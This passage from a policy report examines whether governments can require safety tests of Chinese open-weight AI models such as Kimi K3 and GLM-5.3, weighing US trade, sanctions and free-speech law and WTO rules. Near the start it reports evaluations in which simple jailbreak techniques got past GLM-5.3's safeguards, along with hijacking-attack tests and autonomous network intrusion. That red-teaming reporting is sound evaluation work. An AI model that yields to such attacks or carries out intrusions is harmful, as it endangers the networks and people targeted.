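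CAISI has also published findings that a propagandist would have left out. It found V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks had worked on GLM-5.2, and that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests. (It did not refuse any of the ten ExploitBench tasks in the safeguard test, which had no openly malicious purpose.)

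Outsiders can't check the results of private tests, such as CAISI's hijacking test. CAISI has a good reason to keep these tests private, since developers could otherwise train their models on the answers, but a developer whose model failed one would have to trust CAISI's result.

CAISI's treatment of safeguards is also debatable. In that part of the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran the American models with their filters on and the Chinese models without adding any. CAISI explains that someone who runs open weights on their own computers would encounter each type of model this way. That is fair for downloads but may be unfair to Z.ai's hosted service, which CAISI didn't test.

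Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3 should be read with more caution because Anthropic competes with Z.ai. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. This is consistent with Irregular's finding that GLM-5.3 refused none of its attack scenarios. Still, a government that wants to act on such a result should repeat the test itself, ideally with another country's institute, as with K3.

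### Could such a test be a condition of release?

K3 is the only one of these four models for which the government assessment came out before the weights did.

| Model | First public release | Weights published | Government assessment published | Assessment relative to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | November 6, 2025 | December 12, 2025 | 36 days after |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | June 16, 2026 | July 17, 2026 | 31 days after |
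| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | July 27, 2026 | July 23, 2026 | 4 days before |
| GLM-5.3 | August 14, 2026 | About August 28, 2026 | September 17, 2026 | About 20 days after |

The K3 assessment was early partly because the testers did so little testing. UK AISI planned to give K3 the same tests as other open-weight models only after Moonshot had published the weights, when the results could no longer influence the decision to publish them.

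Running a benchmark takes less time than checking the settings, reading the logs and testing for other dangers. Japan's institute ran GLM-5.3 through all 41 ExploitBench tasks in about 74 hours of computing, at an estimated cost of $679. A larger model such as K3 needs more expensive hardware, but a well-funded agency could still run a benchmark on it within days. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 in 22 days and published it nine days later.

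UK AISI and CAISI could publish a warning, but they had no power to make Moonshot wait. Z.ai voluntarily waited two weeks after GLM-5.3's hosted launch to release the model's weights. The company had warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would use the time to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

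A test used as a condition of release also needs a pass mark, but these assessments rank models against each other instead of setting one. K3 was "significantly below" the strongest American models, but it could still break into a small, badly defended network without human help. Whether that should count as a pass depends on how much harm a government will tolerate from a model that nobody can withdraw. The NSA's classified threshold may include such a limit, but the framework that uses it reportedly covers only American models.

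A test that finds a dangerous ability is more informative than one that finds none. If GLM-5.3 produces working attacks on seven tasks, it has the ability, whatever its developer says. If it produces none, the testers may have used the wrong settings or given it too little computing time. Japan's institute makes this point about open-weight models in particular, because attackers can change the tools, information and instructions until something works. A regulator could therefore safely refuse a model based on a test run without the developer's help, but should be more cautious about approving one.

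For these reasons, a test without the developer's help can't work as a condition of publishing the weights, but it could be a condition of offering the model domestically. A government could forbid domestic companies from selling or hosting a powerful new model until government testers had finished, which would take three to five weeks at CAISI's recent pace. A foreign developer that wanted American or British customers on launch day would then have a commercial reason to hand over the model a month early.

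## Can an untested model be stopped like an imported product?

Governments already require tests for many physical goods before anyone can sell them, wherever the factory is. In the United States, for example, a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts, often one in China, tests samples of a toy. The American importer then issues a certificate based on the results and is legally responsible for it. Inspectors at the port can open the container and refuse the toys entry. If the toys have already left the port, the customs service can demand them back, and an importer that doesn't return them can lose a financial guarantee. The government doesn't need power over the Chinese factory, because it can punish the importer and hold the goods.

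These controls don't work for a file transfer. When somebody in Ohio downloads Kimi K3, nobody files customs papers, and the weights arrive as encrypted internet traffic that inspectors don't open. The closest thing to an importer is whoever downloaded the file, which could be a large cloud company or a student with a rented server. Refusing entry would require a national internet filter like China's. Unlike port inspectors, who can still stop later shipments of a doll if they miss the first, the filter would have to work every time, because one downloaded copy of a model can be duplicated to supply a whole country.

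Of the controls used on imported products, the certificate would transfer best to AI models. It could identify the exact model the laboratory tested by including a hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters even one number in the weights. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) advises companies to record the hashes of the models they run. But every derivative model has a new hash, so a rule requiring an exact match would leave nearly all of them without a certificate.

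American law has a system for controlling technology that leaves the country. The June order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 treated foreigners' access to a hosted model as an export that needed a licence (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). There is no equivalent system for models coming in, so officials who want to restrict Chinese models have looked at powers that Congress granted for other purposes.

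### From an import ban to a disclosure plan

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed the simplest kind of import ban in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's R1 model became popular. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which Congress didn't pass, would have banned importing AI technology developed in China, with up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. It made no exception for models that had passed a safety test. Read literally, the ban would have applied even to a student who downloaded R1.

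The Trump administration considered narrower measures that year, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List and drafted supply-chain rules aimed at their open models. The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. That order would have made a cloud company something like an importer, with a strong financial reason to test the models it hosted. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all of these plans.

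Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived proposals to restrict foreign models in July 2026. Just Security lists the ideas officials floated that month, including export controls, an emergency declaration, a ban on government use, warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, disclosure rules and informal pressure. The officials also accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, which Moonshot denies. TechRepublic reports that China's Commerce Ministry rejected the allegations on July 27 and threatened countermeasures.

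Despite talk of a ban, the US had no broad commercial ban on Chinese open-weight models by mid-October, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). The August testing framework explicitly leaves open models unrestricted once their developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In September the National Security Agency and two other agencies issued a joint advisory, which the House Homeland Security Committee used in its investigation of Chinese models. Congress had meanwhile advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

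The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the clearest new restriction, a November rule that aims to stop companies from getting round export controls by renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule may slow the training of the next Chinese model, but it doesn't restrict the use of an existing one.

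That month officials were also considering requiring companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, the aim was to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. A disclosure rule would at least help a regulator find foreign models inside domestic products. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) argues that such labels would mean little without published test results. That seems right, because customers would learn only the model's nationality from the label.

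### What the existing powers could do

| Power | What it can prohibit | Could it allow a model after a test? | Who would be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department rules on foreign technology | Supplying, hosting or using technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control | Yes, but only for those companies' models | The developer, domestic hosts and resellers, and users if the rule includes them |
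| Emergency economic powers | Payments to a foreign company and other dealings with it | Yes, through a licence | Any American who deals with the company |
| Entity List | Exports to a listed company | Not usefully | The exporter |
| Trade Commission order | Importing goods that infringe someone's rights, or selling them afterwards | No | The importer or seller |
| Ban on government purchase | Use by agencies and, depending on the rule, their contractors | Yes, easily | Agencies and contractors |

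The Commerce Department's rules on information and communications technology and services (ICTS) come closest to an import control for software. They are based on a 2019 executive order that covers the "acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in, or use" of technology from companies subject to a foreign adversary, such as China. Because the order covers transfer and use, the department doesn't have to intercept anything at a border.

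In June 2024 the department used these rules to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. It reasoned that Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services, and that antivirus software has deep access to a user's computer. Kaspersky had to stop new sales in July and updates at the end of September, and American resellers had to stop too. Existing users could keep the software without penalty, but antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so most had good reason to switch. A similar ban on K3 would stop American companies from selling access to it, but every existing copy would work as well as before because a downloaded model doesn't need updates.

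*Test, Standardize, Restrict* suggests that Commerce could either designate individual developers, as it did Kaspersky, or follow its January 2025 rule on Chinese and Russian technology in connected vehicles. The vehicle rule looks more like ordinary import control because it covers a whole category of technology, makes carmakers and importers declare that they comply, and lets them apply for permission to do something it otherwise forbids. In a version for AI, test results would help determine which models, developers and uses to restrict. But the vehicle rule exempts most open-source software, so Commerce would have to depart from that precedent to cover published weights.

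The ICTS rules also let Commerce approve a transaction with conditions, and passing CAISI's tests could be one. But the department has to find a risk connected with a foreign adversary. If Mistral in France and Moonshot in Beijing released equally dangerous models, Commerce could demand a test only from Moonshot. Commerce banned Kaspersky's products even though the company had offered to let independent reviewers verify them, so a Chinese developer might doubt that good test results would be enough for approval.

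### Emergency powers and the Berman Amendment

The ICTS order draws its authority from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. Once the president declares an emergency over a foreign threat, the Act allows the government to block or regulate dealings with foreign companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the summer that sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Sanctions would probably end any revenue-sharing deal between Moonshot and an American cloud company. The Treasury often licenses exceptions to its sanctions, so it could in principle allow business involving any model that had passed a test.

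Free downloads are much harder to restrict under this Act because of an exemption that Representative Howard Berman got through Congress in 1988. The president may not use IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "any information or informational materials". Congress added in 1994 that this applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The Act's non-exhaustive list of examples includes publications, films, photographs, compact disks and news wire feeds, but not software or model weights. No court appears to have decided whether weights qualify.

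The government would probably argue that everything on the list contains something for a person to read, watch or hear, while weights are a working part of a machine. That distinction is reasonable, but the text is very broad, and its main exception weakens the government's case. Congress removed some exports from the exemption, including certain export-controlled items, but made no such exception for imports. This suggests Congress thought some controlled technology would otherwise count as informational material. If so, the president could stop an American laboratory from sending its weights to China more easily than he could stop an American from downloading K3.

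Two federal courts interpreted the exemption broadly in 2020, when they blocked President Trump's attempt to use IEEPA against TikTok. They found that banning the app would at least indirectly restrict the videos and messages on it. A court could apply similar reasoning to a chatbot, whose answers are mostly text. But the Treasury's sanctions rules exempt only material that is "fully created and in existence" at the time of the deal. A hosted model generates its answers on request, whereas published weights are complete before anyone downloads them. On the Treasury's interpretation, the exemption may therefore cover downloadable models more clearly than hosted ones.

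IEEPA also requires a foreign interest in some property. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury couldn't sanction the self-running code behind Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service, because nobody could own or control it. Weights released without conditions look somewhat similar to that code. K3's weights differ because Moonshot's licence requires companies that sell access to models and have annual revenue above $20 million to reach a separate agreement with it before commercial use.

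### The Entity List and the Trade Commission

The Entity List is poorly suited to controlling models coming into the country. A company on it can't receive American goods, software or technology covered by the export rules unless the supplier has a licence. When Commerce added the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed in November 2026, it required a licence for every item under those rules and said it would refuse applications by default, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reports. The listing did not prohibit Americans from buying what Megaspeed sells. Just Security understandably calls it puzzling to impose export controls on imports.

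A listing does little to keep a model out. Commerce put Z.ai on the list in January 2025 under the name Zhipu, but the company has since released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Americans can download both. A listing can still frighten customers, who may worry that an ordinary bug report could contain controlled technical information. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government panel had approved DeepSeek for the list too, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

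The International Trade Commission seems more promising at first because it exists to stop unfair imports. A company that believes a foreign rival has stolen its trade secrets or infringed its patents can ask the commission for an exclusion order, which customs officers enforce at the border. Just Security recommends this route for complaints about distillation and says the commission has full power to keep infringing items out.

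Under current US case law, the International Trade Commission can't block a downloaded AI model the way it can block an imported product. The Tariff Act lets the commission act against imported "articles", and in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015) a federal appeals court had to decide whether data files counted. ClearCorrect made clear plastic braces. Its affiliate in Pakistan designed digital models of patients' teeth and sent them to Texas, where ClearCorrect 3D-printed them. The commission ordered ClearCorrect to stop importing the files. The court ruled 2–1 that "articles" means material things and that the commission had no power over electronic transmissions. One of its reasons was that customs officers can't seize a transmission at the border.

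The US International Trade Commission could still act against a server that arrived from China with infringing weights already on it. It could block downloads only if Congress amended the Tariff Act or a court overturned *ClearCorrect*. Even then, it would judge models on infringement regardless of how safe they were, so a dangerous model that infringed nobody's rights could enter.

### Bans on government purchase

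Governments have much more freedom over what they buy. After Congress banned Kaspersky software from federal systems in 2017, the company challenged the ban in court and lost. Two current proposals would place similar restrictions on Chinese AI, according to Zhou.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act on October 1, 2026. It would bar federal agencies from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on those models, with limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Thomson Reuters, for example, probably could not sell federal agencies a product built on its adapted version of Qwen.

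Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would apply only to the Defense Department, but it goes into more detail about derivatives. It names ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and covers any model substantially derived from theirs by fine-tuning, merging, compression or distillation. An American model trained largely on answers from Alibaba's Qwen could therefore count as a Chinese derivative. The department would depend heavily on suppliers' honesty, because a model trained on another model's answers needn't contain any of that model's weights.

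As Zhou describes them, neither proposal would readmit a Chinese model that passed a test, but an agency could add that to its contracts fairly easily. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* gives the example of a security standard from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, that began as voluntary guidance and became a condition of defence contracts. A model-testing standard could develop the same way, and cloud companies might adopt it earlier to satisfy large customers. The article estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular testing by CAISI.

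Cloud companies currently do little of this work in public. Microsoft claimed to have tested DeepSeek's R1 before hosting it, but its documentation now leaves customers to evaluate models that Microsoft doesn't sell directly, including open Chinese ones. A purchasing rule that required test results would at least make some supplier responsible for producing them.

### Are weights protected speech?

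Any rule about publishing weights might have to comply with the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. As a foreign company operating abroad, Moonshot has no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to receive material from other countries. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which people had to ask the Post Office to deliver foreign communist propaganda. An American hub or user could therefore challenge such a rule even though Moonshot couldn't.

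Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They rely on the *Bernstein* litigation of the 1990s, in which Daniel Bernstein challenged the government's demand that he get a licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal court ruled that source code, which programmers write and read, is speech. Mark and Scher argue that the appeals court refused to extend this to object code, which only machines read, because it is used to communicate with a computer and not with people. Weights resemble object code in this respect, since developers don't write them number by number and people can't learn what the developers think by reading K3's 2.8 trillion parameters.

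The appeals court was more cautious. It expressed no opinion on object code, and it later withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case. Mark and Scher partly acknowledge this when they note that *Bernstein* isn't binding.

Another appeals court was more favourable to publishers in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about a program for copying DVDs. It held that computer code can be protected speech even in machine-readable form, since code can also convey information to people. By that reasoning, weights might qualify, because researchers study them to learn how models work. But the court still upheld an order against posting the program, because the law targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. A court could therefore accept that weights are speech and still bar someone from publishing them.

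The reason for a restriction therefore matters a great deal. A rule against models that write working cyberattacks is about function, and *Corley* suggests that courts would be fairly tolerant of it. The standards in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* would also measure "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". This concern has some basis, since Chinese models do repeat official positions on Tiananmen Square and territorial disputes. But if the government kept a model off the market because of the political views in its output, the case would closely resemble *Lamont*, and the government would probably lose.

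An approval rule also raises the problem of prior restraint, requiring permission before publication instead of punishing harm afterwards. American courts are very suspicious of this. Mark and Scher distinguish a direct ban on publishing particular information from a licensing system with fair procedures. The government can justify a direct ban only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow approval of AI models as a licensing system, even if weights turn out to be speech.

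The Supreme Court described those procedures in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide within a short fixed time, the applicant must get a prompt court ruling, and the government must prove its case. The encryption licence in *Bernstein* failed partly because it lacked such safeguards. If the same standard applied to model weights, a rule that kept a model off the market until an agency responded, with no deadline, would be vulnerable to challenge. The rule would be much more likely to survive if it gave CAISI 30 days and then required it to either go to court or allow the release.

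Mark and Scher consider administrative law the larger obstacle. They think an approval system would need a new statute, because courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency takes on a question of great economic or political importance. A general testing requirement built on the ICTS rules could be challenged on the same ground. Mark and Scher also worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI, because a model can go from the best available to outdated in a few months.

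### Security or protection?

The House Homeland Security Committee cites Huawei and ZTE in its case for acting early. In 2012 another House committee warned that the two Chinese companies' equipment threatened American networks. Small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The Homeland Security Committee expects models to be harder to remove than equipment, because companies can adapt and rename them. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committee wants to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

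Chinese law is another reason for concern. Harrell (2025), in *Managing the Risks of China's Access to U.S. Data*, explains that Chinese companies must support national intelligence work and report software flaws to the government within 48 hours of finding them, which could give state hackers time to use a flaw before anyone fixes it. He also notes that a public list of major cyber incidents since 2006 appears to include none in which Beijing clearly relied on a large Chinese technology company. The risks come mainly from hosted services and from software that keeps receiving updates from China. If Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, the model does not need to send data to Alibaba.

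Downloaded models do have risks of their own. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write seriously insecure code when the request mentioned a subject that Beijing considers sensitive. An American software company could unknowingly pass such flaws on to its customers. Either restricting domestic use or testing the model would help reduce this risk.

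An import rule is far less effective against criminals. The House Homeland Security Committee describes attacks in the autumn of 2026 on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Even if South Korea had banned that model from its market, an attacker abroad could still have used it. The risk of misuse is therefore a good reason to test a model before it is released, but a poor one for banning South Korean companies from running it afterwards.

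Critics suspect that security is partly an excuse to protect American companies. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, wrote in July that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months those laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. But OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly oppose a blanket ban.

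A ban would heavily burden small companies. In an Atlantic Council article, JP Schnapper-Casteras cites a survey in which nearly half of the start-up founders used open-weight models in their products. He also asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model improved by an American start-up, or a derivative later hosted in Europe. He works for a venture capital firm that invests in AI, but his questions are fair. The Senate's definition of derivatives settles them only for the Defense Department.

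Published tests would make a restriction look less like protectionism, as *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues, because allies and courts could examine the evidence. But the article weakens this case by also urging the United States to "degrade China's AI developers". It proposes the same safety standards for American and foreign models, but the ICTS rules it would use to enforce them don't cover a purely American model from Nvidia. Imposing the same test on Nvidia and Moonshot would require a new law.

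## Do trade agreements allow a country to demand tests of foreign models?

A law that imposed the same test on Nvidia and Moonshot would also have to comply with the country's trade agreements. The United States, China and nearly every other country with a notable AI developer belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose agreements limit how members may treat foreign goods and services. Governments have considerable freedom under these agreements to require safety tests, but much less to require them only of foreigners.

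Only governments can bring a WTO case, so the Chinese developer Moonshot would have to persuade its government to bring one. Because no WTO panel has ruled on an AI safety test, lawyers have to predict the outcome from cases about asbestos, cigarettes and online gambling.

### Is a model a good or a service?

The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (the TBT Agreement) governs compulsory requirements for goods and the tests that check them, but excludes services. The WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (GATS) covers services, including those that a company in one country supplies to customers in another, a description that fits a chatbot on a Beijing server fairly well.

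A server shipped with model weights on its disks is a good, but a download is harder to classify. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 gets a finished file to keep, much like software on a disc, but nothing physical crosses the border. The EU has long argued that anything a company delivers electronically is a service, while the United States has been more open to applying the rules on goods. If a laboratory gives its weights away and has no customers, the download might be neither a good nor a service, because it isn't clear that anyone is trading anything.

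No tribunal has decided whether trade agreements allow a country to demand tests of foreign AI models, and governments haven't settled the question by negotiation. IISD's *International Trade and Artificial Intelligence* noted that the WTO work programme meant to resolve it for digital products was still unfinished after 25 years. The programme lapsed in 2026, according to ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026).

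*Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, calls classifying generative AI generally as goods "legally and strategically untenable" and starts from the rules on services. This is convincing for hosted models but less so for weights that a user stores and runs locally. Governments have also treated some AI rules as rules about goods. For example, the EU notified its draft AI Act to the TBT committee in 2021, although the draft also covered AI inside physical products. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) lists whether AI fits the TBT Agreement as an unresolved challenge.

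The answer affects how much a government has to justify:

| Question | If the model is a good | If it is a service |
|---|---|---|
| Must foreign models get treatment as good as domestic ones? | Yes (TBT Article 2.1) | Only in sectors where the country has made a commitment (GATS Article XVII) |
| Must models from all WTO members get equal treatment? | Yes (TBT Article 2.1) | Yes, apart from listed exemptions (GATS Article II) |
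| Is there a limit on how burdensome the rule may be? | Yes (TBT Articles 2.2 and 5.1.2) | A weaker one, in committed sectors (GATS Article VI) |
| Must the government show other members a draft? | Usually (TBT Articles 2.9 and 5.6) | No, but it must publish the rule (GATS Article III) |

Many countries made trade commitments on computer services in the 1990s, before today's AI models existed. In a 2009 case about Chinese restrictions on foreign media, the WTO's Appellate Body held that China's commitment on distributing sound recordings also covered music sent over the internet. A tribunal could similarly decide that commitments on computer services cover hosted AI, but none has done so.

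### What the rules would require of a test

Under Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement, a technical regulation must not be "more trade-restrictive than necessary" to achieve a legitimate objective. Legitimate objectives include national security and human health and safety. In practice, the complaining country must identify a less restrictive measure that would work as well. If China could show that a five-day test gave CAISI as much confidence as a five-week one, the longer test would be vulnerable to challenge.

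Article 5 also limits how a government may test foreign products. It must test them as quickly as it can, and in an order that does not favour domestic ones. It may ask only for the information it needs, and it must protect trade secrets. When a product changes after passing, any further test must be limited to checking that it still complies. A government that demanded a complete new test for each of the roughly 200 Qwen derivatives that appear every day would therefore struggle to defend its rule.

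Article 2.8 requires governments, where appropriate, to regulate a product's performance rather than its design. This favours a capability threshold over a compute threshold, since compute is a measure of how the model was made. But both agreements would normally require the government to publish the threshold. If the United States made its testing framework compulsory, the NSA's classified benchmarks would be hard to reconcile with that duty, although members may withhold information for security reasons.

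A government doesn't have to prove that a model will cause a disaster. In *EC–Asbestos* (2001), Canada challenged a French ban on asbestos and lost. The Appellate Body held that a country may choose its own level of health protection and may rely in good faith on a respected minority scientific opinion. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI and argues that precaution can help states defend against trade claims, though it doesn't release them from their trade obligations. The evidence on asbestos was much older and stronger than the evidence on AI and biological weapons. Governments have more evidence on hacking, such as K3's complete attack on a simulated company network.

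If the services agreement applied and a test breached it, the government could defend the test under Article XIV, which permits measures necessary to protect human life or public order. The government would still have to avoid discriminating arbitrarily between countries with similar conditions.

### The security exceptions

Governments that single out Chinese technology usually cite national security. Article XIV *bis* of the WTO services agreement lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in listed circumstances. These include action relating to nuclear materials or military supplies and, most relevant to AI, action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Article XXI of the GATT, the main WTO agreement on goods, has nearly the same wording.

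The United States maintains that each country can judge for itself whether the security exception applies, but WTO panels have disagreed. In *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019), Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods from crossing Russian territory. The panel decided that it could review whether there was an emergency, which it defined as something like armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or general instability in or around a state. It also required the country invoking the exception to define its security interests in good faith and to choose a measure that could plausibly protect them. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly met the panel's definition of an emergency.

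The United States lost disputes over the same exception in December 2022. One set of panels found that a worldwide glut of steel wasn't a grave enough emergency to justify American tariffs. Another panel found the same about events in Hong Kong, which the United States had cited to justify requiring Hong Kong exporters to label their goods as Chinese.

No panel has decided whether rivalry over AI, or a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks, could be such an emergency. Ordinary competition between American and Chinese laboratories probably wouldn't qualify. Attacks that the United States could trace to the Chinese state would make a much stronger case. It also appears undecided whether the GATT exception can excuse a breach of the separate TBT Agreement.

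The United States rejected the 2022 rulings and appealed to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since 2019. The unheard appeal left the rulings without legal force. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and China have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, so a Chinese complaint against a European test could end in a binding decision.

### Clauses on source code

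Some newer trade agreements restrict what a regulator can demand to see. Article 19.16 of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which Global Affairs Canada publishes as the *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, bars governments from requiring "the transfer of, or access to, a source code of software" as a condition of importing, selling or using that software. The ban also covers an algorithm "expressed in that source code". The United States declined to renew the USMCA in July 2026, but the agreement remains in force. ICPA found no completed panel report on its digital-trade chapter.

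Article 14.17 of the trans-Pacific agreement (reproduced in Intellectual Property Watch's *TPP Article 14.17*, 2015) contains a similar ban, but it covers only "mass-market software" and excludes software for critical infrastructure. The United States withdrew from the agreement, but the remaining countries kept the clause, and Britain has since joined them.

Both clauses protect only software owned by someone from another member country. China belongs to neither agreement, so Moonshot and DeepSeek can't benefit. The clauses matter more when Canada wants to test an American model or Britain wants to test a Japanese one.

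Most safety tests wouldn't need source code, since testers can work from a model's answers. Irion (2022) is concerned that source-code clauses could also hinder independent audits and rules that give testers access to a system's technical interfaces. The USMCA's wording doesn't obviously restrict such measures, because an interface for sending questions to a model reveals neither source code nor an algorithm written in that code.

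It is less certain that the clause covers model weights. The USMCA defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps", and a file of learned numbers is neither that nor source code in the ordinary sense. But a developer could argue that the weights determine what the program does, and that the clause would protect little if a regulator could demand them. No tribunal has ruled on this question. The technology industry apparently doesn't want to rely on the developer's argument. CCIA (2025), a trade association that represents Google, Meta and other large companies, proposed a new annex in its comments on the agreement's review. The annex would stop governments from requiring disclosure of weights as a condition of marketing an AI product.

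The clauses probably also don't cover internal test records, such as a table of results or a report on a failed safeguard. But the scripts that ran the tests are source code. A regulator that wanted to repeat a developer's evaluation could instead ask for the questions, settings and scores, then write its own scripts.

If weights did count as source code, regulators would need an exception. The USMCA lets a regulator obtain code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks. Public Citizen (2025), an American consumer group, argues that limiting access to specific investigations allows redress only after someone has documented harm. That may be too pessimistic, because "inspection" and "examination" could describe a check on one named model before its launch. A standing rule requiring every developer to hand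 over its code before launch looks much more like the condition the clause prohibits.

The trans-Pacific exceptions are less useful to testers. The Software Freedom Law Center's *TPP Article 14.17* lists disclosure for regulatory compliance among them, but the text only allows a government to require changes to source code to make software comply with the law, which a regulator can do without seeing the code. The EU-UK exceptions are broader, since that agreement's clause doesn't affect regulators' demands under laws on the public safety of users online.

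Both the USMCA and the trans-Pacific agreement also have a broader security exception than the WTO's. They let a member take any measure "it considers necessary" for its essential security, and they don't limit this to listed circumstances. An American or Canadian government that demanded a model's weights to test for biological weapons risks would have a good argument under this exception.

### Comparing three designs

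| Design | Does it treat foreign models worse? | Likely defence | What no tribunal has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for every model above a capability threshold | Not explicitly | Safety is a legitimate objective | How much testing of an AI model is necessary |
| Test only for models from named countries | Yes | The security exceptions | Whether a dispute over AI can be an emergency in international relations |
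| Test that exempts domestic open models | Yes | A claim that domestic open models pose less risk | Whether open and closed models are similar enough to compare |

A requirement to test every model above a capability threshold is the easiest to defend, because the government can justify it entirely by the danger these models pose. In Chile, nearly every model above the threshold would be foreign, but that alone wouldn't make the rule discriminatory, because Chile would also test an equally capable domestic model.

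A neutral rule can still discriminate in practice. Suppose the United States barred cloud companies from hosting any powerful model until CAISI had tested it, but accepted only American models for testing before launch. OpenAI could then launch on the day it chose, while Moonshot's American customers would have to wait three to five weeks. Offering every developer the same chance to test before launch would remove most of this problem, even if Moonshot declined the offer.

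A test under the Commerce Department's rules on foreign adversaries' technology would apply only to models from named countries, which conflicts directly with the duty to treat all WTO members equally. The US government could argue that conditions in China are different because Chinese companies must assist the intelligence services. That helps justify a check for backdoors or data transfers, but not a test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, since a French model with the same abilities would be just as dangerous. The government would probably have to rely on the security exception, and the 2022 rulings suggest that this defense could fail.

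Exempting domestic open models is the hardest choice to defend. The United States has lost two similar cases. In 2009 it banned flavoured cigarettes but exempted menthol. Most of the banned clove cigarettes came from Indonesia, while nearly all the menthol ones were American. In 2012 the Appellate Body found that this difference in treatment broke Article 2.1 of the TBT Agreement. In *US–Gambling* (2005), the Appellate Body accepted that a ban on online betting could protect public morals and order, but found that the United States hadn't shown that the ban applied equally to American companies taking remote bets on horse races.

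An exemption for Nvidia's open models would have the same weakness. A criminal can download Nvidia's weights as easily as Moonshot's, so the government would struggle to justify testing only Moonshot's. China has little to complain about in the White House framework's reported exemption for American open models while testing is voluntary. The conflict would arise if Congress made the tests compulsory for Moonshot and kept the exemption for Nvidia.

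Congress could avoid that conflict by exempting all open models, regardless of where they were developed. This would probably satisfy trade law, but Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and most of the other foreign models that Americans use would go untested.

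## Can app stores, cloud companies and model hubs be made to enforce the requirement?

A government could forbid intermediaries, the companies between the developer and the user, to supply any powerful model that has no test certificate. A developer in Beijing can ignore a foreign regulator, but intermediaries such as Apple, Microsoft and Hugging Face can't easily do so in countries where they have staff and customers. How well the ban would work depends mostly on what each kind of intermediary can see.

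| Intermediary | What it can see | What it can block | How users get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| App store | The app and its developer, but not the model on the server | New downloads and updates | The developer's website, or an app from another source |
| Cloud company selling access to a model | The exact weights | Its own service | Another host |
| Cloud company renting out machines | The customer and the hardware, but usually not the weights | The customer's account | Another cloud, or their own machines |
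| Routing service | The model requested and the company running it | Requests to that model or company | Going to the host directly |
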